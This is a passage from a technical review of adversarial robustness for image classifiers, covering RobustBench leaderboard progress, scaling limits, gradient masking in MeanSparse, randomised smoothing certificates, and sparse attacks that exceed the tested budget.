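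A program can also verify a successful automated attack by comparing each altered picture with the original, to confirm that the change is within the budget, and checking that the defence mislabels it. This works whether the agent understood the defence or got lucky. The same comparison with the originals would have exposed the error in the first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

*Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, argues that automated research should become the minimum test for new defences. Agents can reasonably be used this way, as AutoAttack was, provided that nobody treats a pass as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a defence has a serious weakness, and an agent finds such weaknesses 37% of the time. By the formula in the third section, a failed attack should lower that confidence only to 85%. If the agent did as well on real code as the best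 ensemble did on the exercises, the confidence would fall to 54%, so the defence would still be more likely than not to have a serious weakness.

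## How much of the progress on the leaderboards is real?

AutoAttack is most reliable on networks with plain adversarial training, which make up most of RobustBench. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 rose from 44% to about 74%. Most of that rise looks genuine, but further gains now require a great deal of compute. The newest record, 75.3%, depends on a component that partly masks gradients, so it needs to be assessed separately.

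### The record so far

The natural starting point is the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, a 2019 training method with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, kept 52.8% robust accuracy under the attack used in *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022). *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) measured 61.1% under PGD for a network trained with extra unlabelled pictures, though AutoAttack would probably have given a lower figure. Two groups, led by Zekai Wang and ShengYun Peng, raised the record above 70% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues then reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues modified the same network and reported 75.28% in *MeanSparse* (2024).

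The table shows milestones and skips several records between 2019 and 2023.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | AutoAttack |
| 2019 | TRADES | – | 52.8% | Guided version of PGD |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | – | 61.1% | PGD |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang's group | 93.3% | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | ShengYun Peng's group | 93.3% | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
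| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the previous model | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued the leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard then listed 98 models for this threat model, with MeanSparse first and no model from after 2024. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) had listed the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, probably using an older copy of the ranking.

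On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, Amini and colleagues report a record robust accuracy of 62.12%, with 78.9% clean accuracy. The network they modified had a robust accuracy of 59.56%. On CIFAR-100, they raised the record from 42.67% to 44.78%.

### Mostly more pictures

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training pictures far better than on new ones. Amini and colleagues tested the 2023 network from Peng's group. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.2% on the training pictures and 93.3% on the test pictures, a gap of 6 points. Under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy fell to 93.4% and 73.9%, a gap of almost 20 points. The network can evidently learn to be robust on pictures it has seen, so training on more pictures should help.

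The first extra pictures were unlabelled photographs. They are useful because adversarial training largely teaches a network to keep its answer when the pixels change slightly, and an existing classifier can make a good guess at the right answer. Later groups generated as many pictures as they wanted with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. By 2023 some training sets held 50 million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their best model, or 6,000 for every real training picture in CIFAR-10.

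One network trained only on synthetic pictures reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy, better than the 2023 records. But the generators that made those pictures had learned from real ones, so the result doesn't mean that real data is unnecessary.

The quality of the synthetic pictures matters too. Researchers measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. One generator's pictures had an FID of 35.5 when it used five steps per picture and 1.8 when it used twenty. Adversarial training on the better pictures gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing.

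Larger networks also raised scores, but only with enough data to train them. The 2023 network from Zekai Wang's group had 267 million weights and scored 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million weights on more pictures, and it scored 71.6%.

Training recipes had improved along the way. Bartoldson and colleagues took almost all of theirs from Zekai Wang's group, including the TRADES loss, a ten-step PGD attack on every image, and a running average of the weights. Their 3-point gain over that group therefore came from more compute, better synthetic images and a better balance between network size and data, rather than from a new idea about robustness.

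### How much more would it cost?

To find that balance, Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the loss on attacked test pictures, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. Lower picture quality raises B and E. The best values of N and D grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times as much computing calls for a network and a dataset that are each about ten times as large.

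The fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching the accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 2024 record took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from extending the curve across nine orders of magnitude, into a region where it is nearly flat and a small error in the exponent changes the result enormously. If the distance from the floor shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to −0.10, removing nine tenths of what remains would take 10¹⁰ times as much computing. With an exponent of −0.12, it would take about 200 million times as much, or about fifty times less. Two ways of fitting the curve also give different values for E, 0.48 and 0.52, and converting loss into accuracy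 required a further approximation.

Neither multiple is feasible in practice, so the conclusion that computing power alone won't solve the problem is much more reliable than the number itself. That conclusion applies to one training method and one family of networks, WideResNets. A more efficient method would follow a different curve.

### People fail on some of the same pictures

The predicted limit of 90% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could exist because some altered pictures no longer match their original labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the altered versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the altered versions.

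The three people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly on average. If they also labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered pictures correctly, which would give it 85% on the whole set under the same assumption.

The team called a picture valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, and many clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The rest showed no recognisable object. Fort had raised the possibility of such invalid pictures, with two examples, in defence of "Ensemble everything everywhere". The new study suggests that they do occur at a budget of 8/255, but far too rarely to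 account for the failures of a broken defence.

| | All pictures | Without the invalid ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People, on average | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Dropping the invalid pictures raises both the model's score and the human score by about 6 points, so the model remains 17 points behind. Any unfairness in the test explains a modest part of the model's errors and almost none of the gap between it and humans.

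The human figure of 90.46% has several weaknesses. All three raters belonged to the research team. Their average was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, and if that means percentage points, they also mislabelled about one in nine of the originals. Those mistakes, which no attack caused, would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%. The team also points out that it did not attack the people. AutoAttack chose the changes to fool a network, and an attacker who could optimise the changes to fool people might do better. The close match between the human figure and the limit in the formula may therefore be partly luck.

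### Evidence that the robustness is real

If adversarial training only blocked the standard attacks, other kinds of attack should break the trained networks. *Guidance Through Surrogate* tested an attack designed to work against masked gradients. It did about as well as AutoAttack and ordinary PGD on the network of Mądry and colleagues, then five years old, and on TRADES, then three years old. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* ran an attack that needs no gradients against its own best network. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under that attack and 61.1% under PGD. The gradient-free attack rarely did better than PGD on any single picture, as expected when the gradients are sound.

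The 2023 records show similar agreement. The two networks had 73.5% and 73.9% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone, and the full AutoAttack lowered these figures by less than 3 points. The same change of attack lowered the accuracy of Kim and Wang's model in the previous section by 22 points.

Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% in 2017 to 93.7% in 2024. Designers can raise robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, for example by changing the balance between the two in TRADES, but here both improved.

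The human study adds a different kind of evidence. AutoAttack sometimes made people see the wrong animal while staying within its budget, which it could do only by changing what the picture showed. Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found in 2023 that adversarial pictures fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. This evidence is stronger than the interpretable gradients in "Ensemble everything everywhere", which required changes far larger than any budget allows.

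Researchers have had much less time to attack the record-setting networks of 2023 and 2024 than older ones. Designers also choose their training recipes using scores from AutoAttack or close substitutes, which can inflate a record by a point or more. Neither problem could plausibly explain a rise of 30 points, most of which came from using more data and computation with a method that researchers have attacked since 2017. But differences of a few tenths of a point between entries mean little, such as the gap of 38 test pictures between the two records of 2023.

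### Has progress stopped?

Carlini used the same leaderboard to argue that the field is stuck. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he plotted the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack over time. In 2020 he had been optimistic, because the points lay roughly on a straight line that seemed to lead to about 90% by 2024. Progress instead levelled off, after about 9,000 papers. He suggested that the field may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker full access to the model and control of every pixel.

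He scaled his plot to allow for the fact that gains get harder near 100%. A simple way to do the same is to look at the odds, the ratio of pictures that survive an attack to pictures that don't. The odds doubled in two years, from 0.79 in 2017 to 1.57 in 2019, when accuracy under attack was 61.1%. Over the next five years they rose to 2.80, which is less than another doubling. This comparison exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, because the 2019 figure comes from PGD and is probably too high.

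The slowdown is real, but "plateaued" is a little strong. Robust errors fell from at least 39% of test pictures in 2019 to 26% in 2024, a reduction of about a third. Given the human study, we also should not have expected the straight line to continue much past 90% on the same test, because that was the level of the three human raters.

VanillaBench found no entries from 2025 or 2026, which also supports Carlini's pessimism. The problem may have become too hard, but another likely reason is the computing power needed to compete. Kai Wang, who worked with a single consumer graphics card, explains that he could not train a network from scratch on the scale of the 2024 record, so he added a component to existing networks instead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also adds a component, and tests it on two networks of modest size. The component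 raised the smaller network's accuracy under a combination of standard attacks by 5 points but somewhat reduced its clean accuracy.

Components added to a robust network need more careful testing than another round of adversarial training, because they can mask gradients.

### The last 1.6 points

MeanSparse is one such component, and it changes a trained network without retraining it. Just before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a weighted sum, it compares every value with the average for its channel, a group of values computed with the same weights. It replaces values close to the average with the average and leaves the rest unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but attackers can exploit them.

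Suppose the average is 2.0 and MeanSparse replaces every value within 0.2 of it with the average. A value of 2.10 becomes 2.0. If an attack raises it to 2.15, the result is still 2.0, so the attack has no effect. If the attack raises it to 2.25, the value passes through unchanged, and the output rises by 0.25 although the input rose by only 0.15.

Inside the band the slope is zero, as it was for the rounding defence in the fourth section, so PGD gets no useful gradient there even if a slightly larger push would work. The masking is only partial. If the values in a channel follow a bell curve, a band of 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the average contains about 16% of them, and the attack can still use the rest. Auto-PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of an undefended network with MeanSparse added to almost 0%, which confirms that an attack can still use the gradients.

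Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and tried to show that it does not explain the gain. They ran these further tests on ResNet-18, a much smaller adversarially trained network than the record-holder:

| Attack | Without MeanSparse | Band of 0.2 standard deviations | Band of 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.6% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Auto-PGD, two losses | 49.1% | 50.4% | 51.4% |
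| PGD, 50 steps | 51.6% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| Adaptive version of PGD | 51.6% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Square Attack | 57.4% | 60.3% | 61.5% |

The best evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness is its gain under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But Square Attack was the weakest attack on every version of the network, so this result can't show whether the gain is real under the worst permitted change.

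The adaptive attack is a weak test of MeanSparse. It adds a penalty for changing values inside the bands, which steers PGD away from changes that MeanSparse would erase. But it does not restore the missing slope, and the same networks kept 3 to 4 points more accuracy under it than under ordinary Auto-PGD. Because it did worse than a standard attack, its results cannot be used to judge how much a well-designed attack would lower accuracy.

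The ten supplementary experiments that Amini and colleagues list omit two obvious tests. One is BPDA, using a slope of 1 in place of the zero slope inside each band. The other is to build adversarial examples on the original network and try them on the modified one. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar check on ME-Net. When they could not see why their attack did not do better, they removed the defence's filling-in step and attacked the bare classifier. The classifier was surprisingly robust by itself, which explained the result and suggested that a better attack on the whole defence would not gain much.

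For MeanSparse, the second test would take little work, because the original network is public and AutoAttack already breaks it on 2,629 pictures. The modified network fails on 2,472, so the record rests on a difference of 157 pictures. If the two missing attacks together broke that many more, the improvement would disappear. RobustBench's rule on usable gradients is meant to exclude models that create this kind of doubt, but it doesn't clearly cover a model whose gradients are only partly zero. Until someone runs these tests on the record-holder itself, 73.7% is the safer figure for the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

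Kai Wang's component got a better test in this respect. The last layer of an ordinary network multiplies the network's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang's replacement measures the distance from those features to a typical example of each class and picks the nearest class. It computes the typical examples partly from the network's first guesses about the current batch of pictures.

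An early version relied on those guesses alone and looked robust, but he found that examples built against the old last layer defeated it. He therefore attacks the final version through both the old last layer and a smoothed copy of the new one, also runs Square Attack, and reports the worst result.

On the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy under this test rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang used a quarter of the test pictures and 40 attack steps instead of 100, so the robust accuracy figure is not comparable with those on the leaderboard. The margin of sampling error is about plus or minus 1.7 points. The label a picture receives can also depend on the other pictures in its batch, which conflicts with RobustBench's requirement that the same picture always get the same answer. A small improvement is plausible, but nobody else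 has tested it yet.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

A leaderboard entry gives the clean accuracy of the robust model, but not that of an ordinary model the user could have chosen instead. Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each of the 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. A negative difference shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy a user loses by choosing the robust model.

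He tried several ordinary models for comparison, because the choice matters. The table gives the average gap for each.

| Ordinary model | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on record | −12.0 | −7.7 | −29.5 | −17.9 |
| Best by the year the robust model appeared | −11.9 | −7.7 | −29.4 | −17.8 |
| Median of the ten best | −11.8 | −7.5 | −27.2 | −16.7 |
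| Median of all | −11.4 | −7.1 | −24.3 | −9.5 |
| Same or similar network design | −7.6 | −3.5 | −17.5 | −8.5 |
| Same design only | −7.9 | −4.0 | −14.0 | −8.5 |

Averages over a whole ranking include many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 for all 98. The gap for the top ten is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet, so it is much larger when there are more classes.

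The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy is lost by choosing robustness. It does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models may have better designs or have learned from hundreds of millions of additional photographs. The last two rows of the table come closer to isolating that effect, but the matches are often poor. Bunzel found a comparison for 184 models, but for 94 of them he had to use a related design because he had no published accuracy for the exact design.

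Some of these substitutes are too weak. For WideResNet-70-16, a very large network that several leading entries use, he took the 95.3% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller, reaches 96.0%, so the large network probably loses more accuracy than he calculates.

On CIFAR-100, dropping the substitutes reduces the average gap from 17.5 points to 14.0, but this leaves only 10 of the 38 models, and they may not be typical. The ImageNet gap of 8.5 points is the most dependable of these figures because all 30 comparisons are exact. But the ordinary networks there were trained with an older recipe, and a newer one would widen the gap. The captions of Bunzel's graphs also don't match his tables. For example, one caption gives the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, but the text gives 75.28%.

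A 6-point loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures can multiply the number of mistakes. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model mislabels 0.5% of these pictures, and the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues mislabels 6.3%, more than twelve times as many. Its error rate is about 60% higher than that of WideResNet-28-10, which mislabels 4%.

The share of inputs that must be attacks before a robust network reduces total errors has still fallen a long way. By the break-even formula in the second section, it was about 15% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. For the 2024 network it is about 3% if the alternative is WideResNet-28-10, and 7% if the alternative is the best ordinary model. These shares depend on the same assumptions as the earlier one, and on attackers staying within 8/255.

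## Does robustness within the tested limits mean security outside them?

A published robust accuracy can mislead when the evaluators miss attacks that their threat model allows, as happened with most of the broken defences described so far. It can also mislead when the threat model leaves out attacks that a real opponent would use. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, for instance, an image with one colour value changed by 9/255 falls outside the test, although nobody would notice the change.

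Certified defences come with a proof that no change allowed by the threat model alters the prediction. The proof rules out attacks within the threat model that testing missed, but not attacks outside it.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and for which a proof covers every change within the budget. As *LiST* (2026) puts it, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true figure:

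$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the gap between those two can be wide or narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The first had ordinary adversarial training and kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then ran a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, for 1,000 seconds on each picture, and it proved nothing about any of the first ten. The second network, trained to be easy to verify, kept 36.7% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 35.8%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. But its clean accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 73.6% for the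 first network.

Many verifiers work with ranges. If a pixel value can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, multiplying it by a weight of 2 gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier calculates such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack that keeps the pixels within their starting ranges can succeed.

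The ranges are usually too wide because this method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy the pixel above, the difference between them is always zero, but the method gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow from layer to layer, so designers have to train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which lowers its accuracy.

Another approach bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the right class leads by 3 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no input change smaller than 1.5 can overturn it. The bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. Ten layers that might each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, so the distance within which the prediction is certified not to change becomes tiny.

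Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building networks from layers that never increase the distance between inputs. They scaled the design to between one and two billion weights and certified up to 8 percentage points more of ImageNet than earlier networks of this kind, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Provable robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a similar type of network reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when tuned for accuracy, but 74% when tuned for provable robustness.

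### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers, so it works with a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns an ordinary "base" classifier into a smoothed one:

1. Train the base classifier on pictures with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so that it learns to cope with noise.
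2. To classify a picture, make many noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and return the most common label.
3. To certify the answer, guess the winning label from 100 copies, then run 100,000 fresh ones. From the count, calculate a lower bound on pA, the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.
4. Take 1 − pA as an upper bound on pB, the probability of the runner-up. If pA is above one half, calculate the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

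The radius, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the base classifier says "cat" for 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies. The lower bound on pA is then about 0.99, and the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. No change with an ℓ2 norm below 1.16 can stop "cat" from being the most likely label.

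The proof asks which base classifier would be the worst possible one, given only that it says "cat" 99% of the time. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary lies directly across the attacker's path. If the attacker moves the picture a distance ‖δ‖ towards that boundary, the probability of "cat" falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the worst case, shifting the input by 1.0 lowers the probability of "cat" to 63%, so "cat" still wins. Shifting it by 1.2 lowers the probability to 47%, which is less than half. Every other base classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of how the network works. The worst case also shows that no larger radius can be guaranteed from this information alone.

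The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28. But it spreads over 3,072 dimensions, so its standard deviation along the attacker's chosen direction is only 0.5, and a change of 1.16 in that direction is a little over two standard deviations.

At the settings Cohen and colleagues used, each picture's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Computing it took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on their hardware. Classifying a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can force more abstentions by pushing pA close to one half.

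### A good guarantee in one norm can be a poor one in another

If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the total change has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of r/√d.

| Picture | Values (d) | ℓ∞ change covered by R = 1.16 | ℓ2 radius needed for the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 5.3/255 | 1.74 (for 8/255) |
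| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 6.09 (for 4/255) |

The same certificate covers two thirds of the standard budget on the small image and less than a fifth on the large one. More copies would hardly help. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Certifying a radius of 6.09 would therefore require σ to be at least 1.6 times the full brightness range. The noisiest ImageNet classifier in the main results of Cohen and colleagues had σ equal to that range, and its accuracy on clean images had already fallen to 44%.

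A different kind of noise is unlikely to help much with the ℓ∞ norm. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that any noise distribution that protects every base classifier against a given ℓ∞ change must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d for nearly every pixel. Going from a CIFAR-10 picture to a 224 × 224 one therefore takes seven times as much noise. They conclude that as pictures get larger, the noise will eventually hide their content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reports that no other noise gives a guarantee that scales much better with dimension than Gaussian noise does, at least when the noise is independent for each pixel.

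Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of this worry. A larger picture tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Enlarging a 56 × 56 picture to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over a block cuts the noise by a factor of four. The enlarged picture can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which gives four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

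This reply works only to the extent that the extra pixels are redundant, and many ImageNet classes differ in fine detail that averaging destroys. Averaging also makes the ℓ∞ guarantee no better than it was at low resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d. For Gaussian noise, this is consistent with Cohen and colleagues, because the bound also contains the typical norm of the noise, which grows as √d. The two factors cancel, leaving a limit of roughly 5σ at any resolution.

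The impossibility results cover only methods that use nothing but the class probabilities under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests getting around them by collecting more information about the base classifier. The verifiers that track ranges do this by examining every layer.

### How much can current methods certify?

In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.4%, from a specialised design called SortNet. The best tested accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.7%. These figures come from different networks, so the 33-point gap combines the accuracy lost by making a network's robustness provable with any errors that attacks have failed to find.

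| Data | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
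| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57% | 19% |

Two preprints from May 2026 report higher certified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certifies 24.8% of ImageNet at a radius of 2.0, about 6 points more than in 2019, and 44.3% of CIFAR-10 at 0.75. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0, with 90.1% clean accuracy.

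By the conversion above, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. The 78.2% would therefore beat the 65.1% that Melis and colleagues certify at 2/255 with a method designed for that norm. A result this strong needs an independent check, because a certificate can be wrong if its assumptions or code are wrong. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the reported radius, as the steep fall between 0.5 and 1.0 shows.

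### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate proves the prediction stays constant near an input, whether or not the prediction is right. With σ = 0.5, a classifier that ignores the picture and outputs "dog" with probability 0.75 would receive a certified radius of 0.34 for every picture.

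A certificate doesn't show that a picture is free of tampering, because an attacked picture can receive one too. Suppose an attacker moves a cat picture a distance of 3, to a point where the smoothed classifier gives "dog" a 99% probability. The system then reports "dog" with a certified radius of 1.16.

The best reply is that a certificate is still useful when the attacker stays within its radius. Suppose the altered picture has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker moved it by less than that. Because distance is the same in both directions, the original lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same label. A certified adversarial example can therefore exist only if the attacker moved the picture at least as far as the certified radius. If the attacker moved it less, the user can be sure that the attack did not change the model's answer, though that answer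 may still be one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

Certified accuracy also remains meaningful. Researchers measure it on unaltered pictures with known labels, so they don't need to know which inputs an attacker has altered. A certified accuracy of 37% at a radius of 1.0 means that at least 37% of those pictures keep the correct label under every attack within that distance. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius, so the disagreement is over whether real attackers will stay within those limits.

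Certificates can also help an attacker, who can use the certified radius to avoid searching where no adversarial example exists. Keeping the certificates private only helps against black-box attackers, because anyone with the model's weights can calculate them.

The other concern is that companies will hear "guarantee" and drop their other protections. Cullen and colleagues argue that this false sense of safety could outweigh the benefit of any improvement in robustness. They compare certificates to privacy guarantees, which can become advertising, but they don't cite cases of companies misled by certificates. The worry about how people will sell certified models is plausible, and it would apply just as well to a leaderboard score.

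### Attacks outside the budget

How far robustness extends past its budget depends partly on geometry. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers every change with an ℓ2 size up to 8/255, about 0.03, but not every larger one, because a larger change could alter a single value by more than the permitted amount. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large. A network may withstand changes its guarantee doesn't cover, but that has to be tested.

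Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) tested it with sparse attacks in *σ-zero*. Their attack changes as few values as possible but may change each one by any amount. This is hard to do with gradients, because the number of changed values is a count and has no useful slope. They replace the count with a smooth sum over all the changes δᵢ:

$$\sum_{i} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + 0.001}$$

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. After every step, the attack cancels all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold when the picture fools the model and lowers it otherwise.

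The table gives the accuracy left when the attack may change 24 or 50 values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

| Data | Network | 24 values | 50 values | Median number needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ | 23.5% | 4.6% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augustin and colleagues, trained for ℓ2 | 25.4% | 2.5% | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Croce and Hein, trained for ℓ1 | 61.4% | 27.0% | 32 |
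| CIFAR-10 | Jiang and colleagues, trained for ℓ1 | 44.6% | 17.1% | 20 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 17.4% | 4.1% | 5 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ | 23.1% | 12.6% | 3 |
| ImageNet | Debenedetti and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ | 49.3% | 34.9% | 23 |

Changing 50 of an image's values, or 1.6% of them, defeats the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network almost completely. The networks trained against ℓ1 attacks do better, probably because an ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so the training attack can make large changes to a few values. Robustness seems to extend to attacks that resemble the ones used in training.

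The ImageNet rows are harder to interpret. An attack needs to change a median of only 3 values to fool Engstrom and colleagues' network, fewer than for the undefended one. But pictures that a network mislabels without any attack count as needing zero changes, and adversarial training usually increases the number of such pictures, which can lower the median. The gap between the two ℓ∞-trained networks is also larger than the gap between the weaker one and the undefended network.

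These sparse changes are large by other measures. Changing 11 values by the full brightness range gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.3, about twice the largest the ℓ∞ budget allows, and the specks may be visible. The results therefore don't contradict the networks' published scores. They matter when an attacker needs the picture to remain recognisable but doesn't mind if it looks damaged.

The sparse results don't measure robustness to stickers and other patches, though the two cases are related. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 75 colour values, which would be more than enough to fool the network if the attacker could scatter them. In a patch they must all be in one place, which may not be where the network is most sensitive.

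Moving the picture can exceed the budget by even more. If a 32 × 32 picture is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips 32 pixels where black meets white, which changes 96 colour values by the full range. The ℓ2 norm of this change is 9.8, nearly 20 times the leaderboard's limit, yet a person would see the same picture. Cullen and colleagues point to rotations and shifts as attacks that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover.

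Designers can train a network against several kinds of image change at once. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) used four: ℓ2 changes, ℓ∞ changes, slight bending of the image, and shifts in colour. Its best network had the following accuracies.

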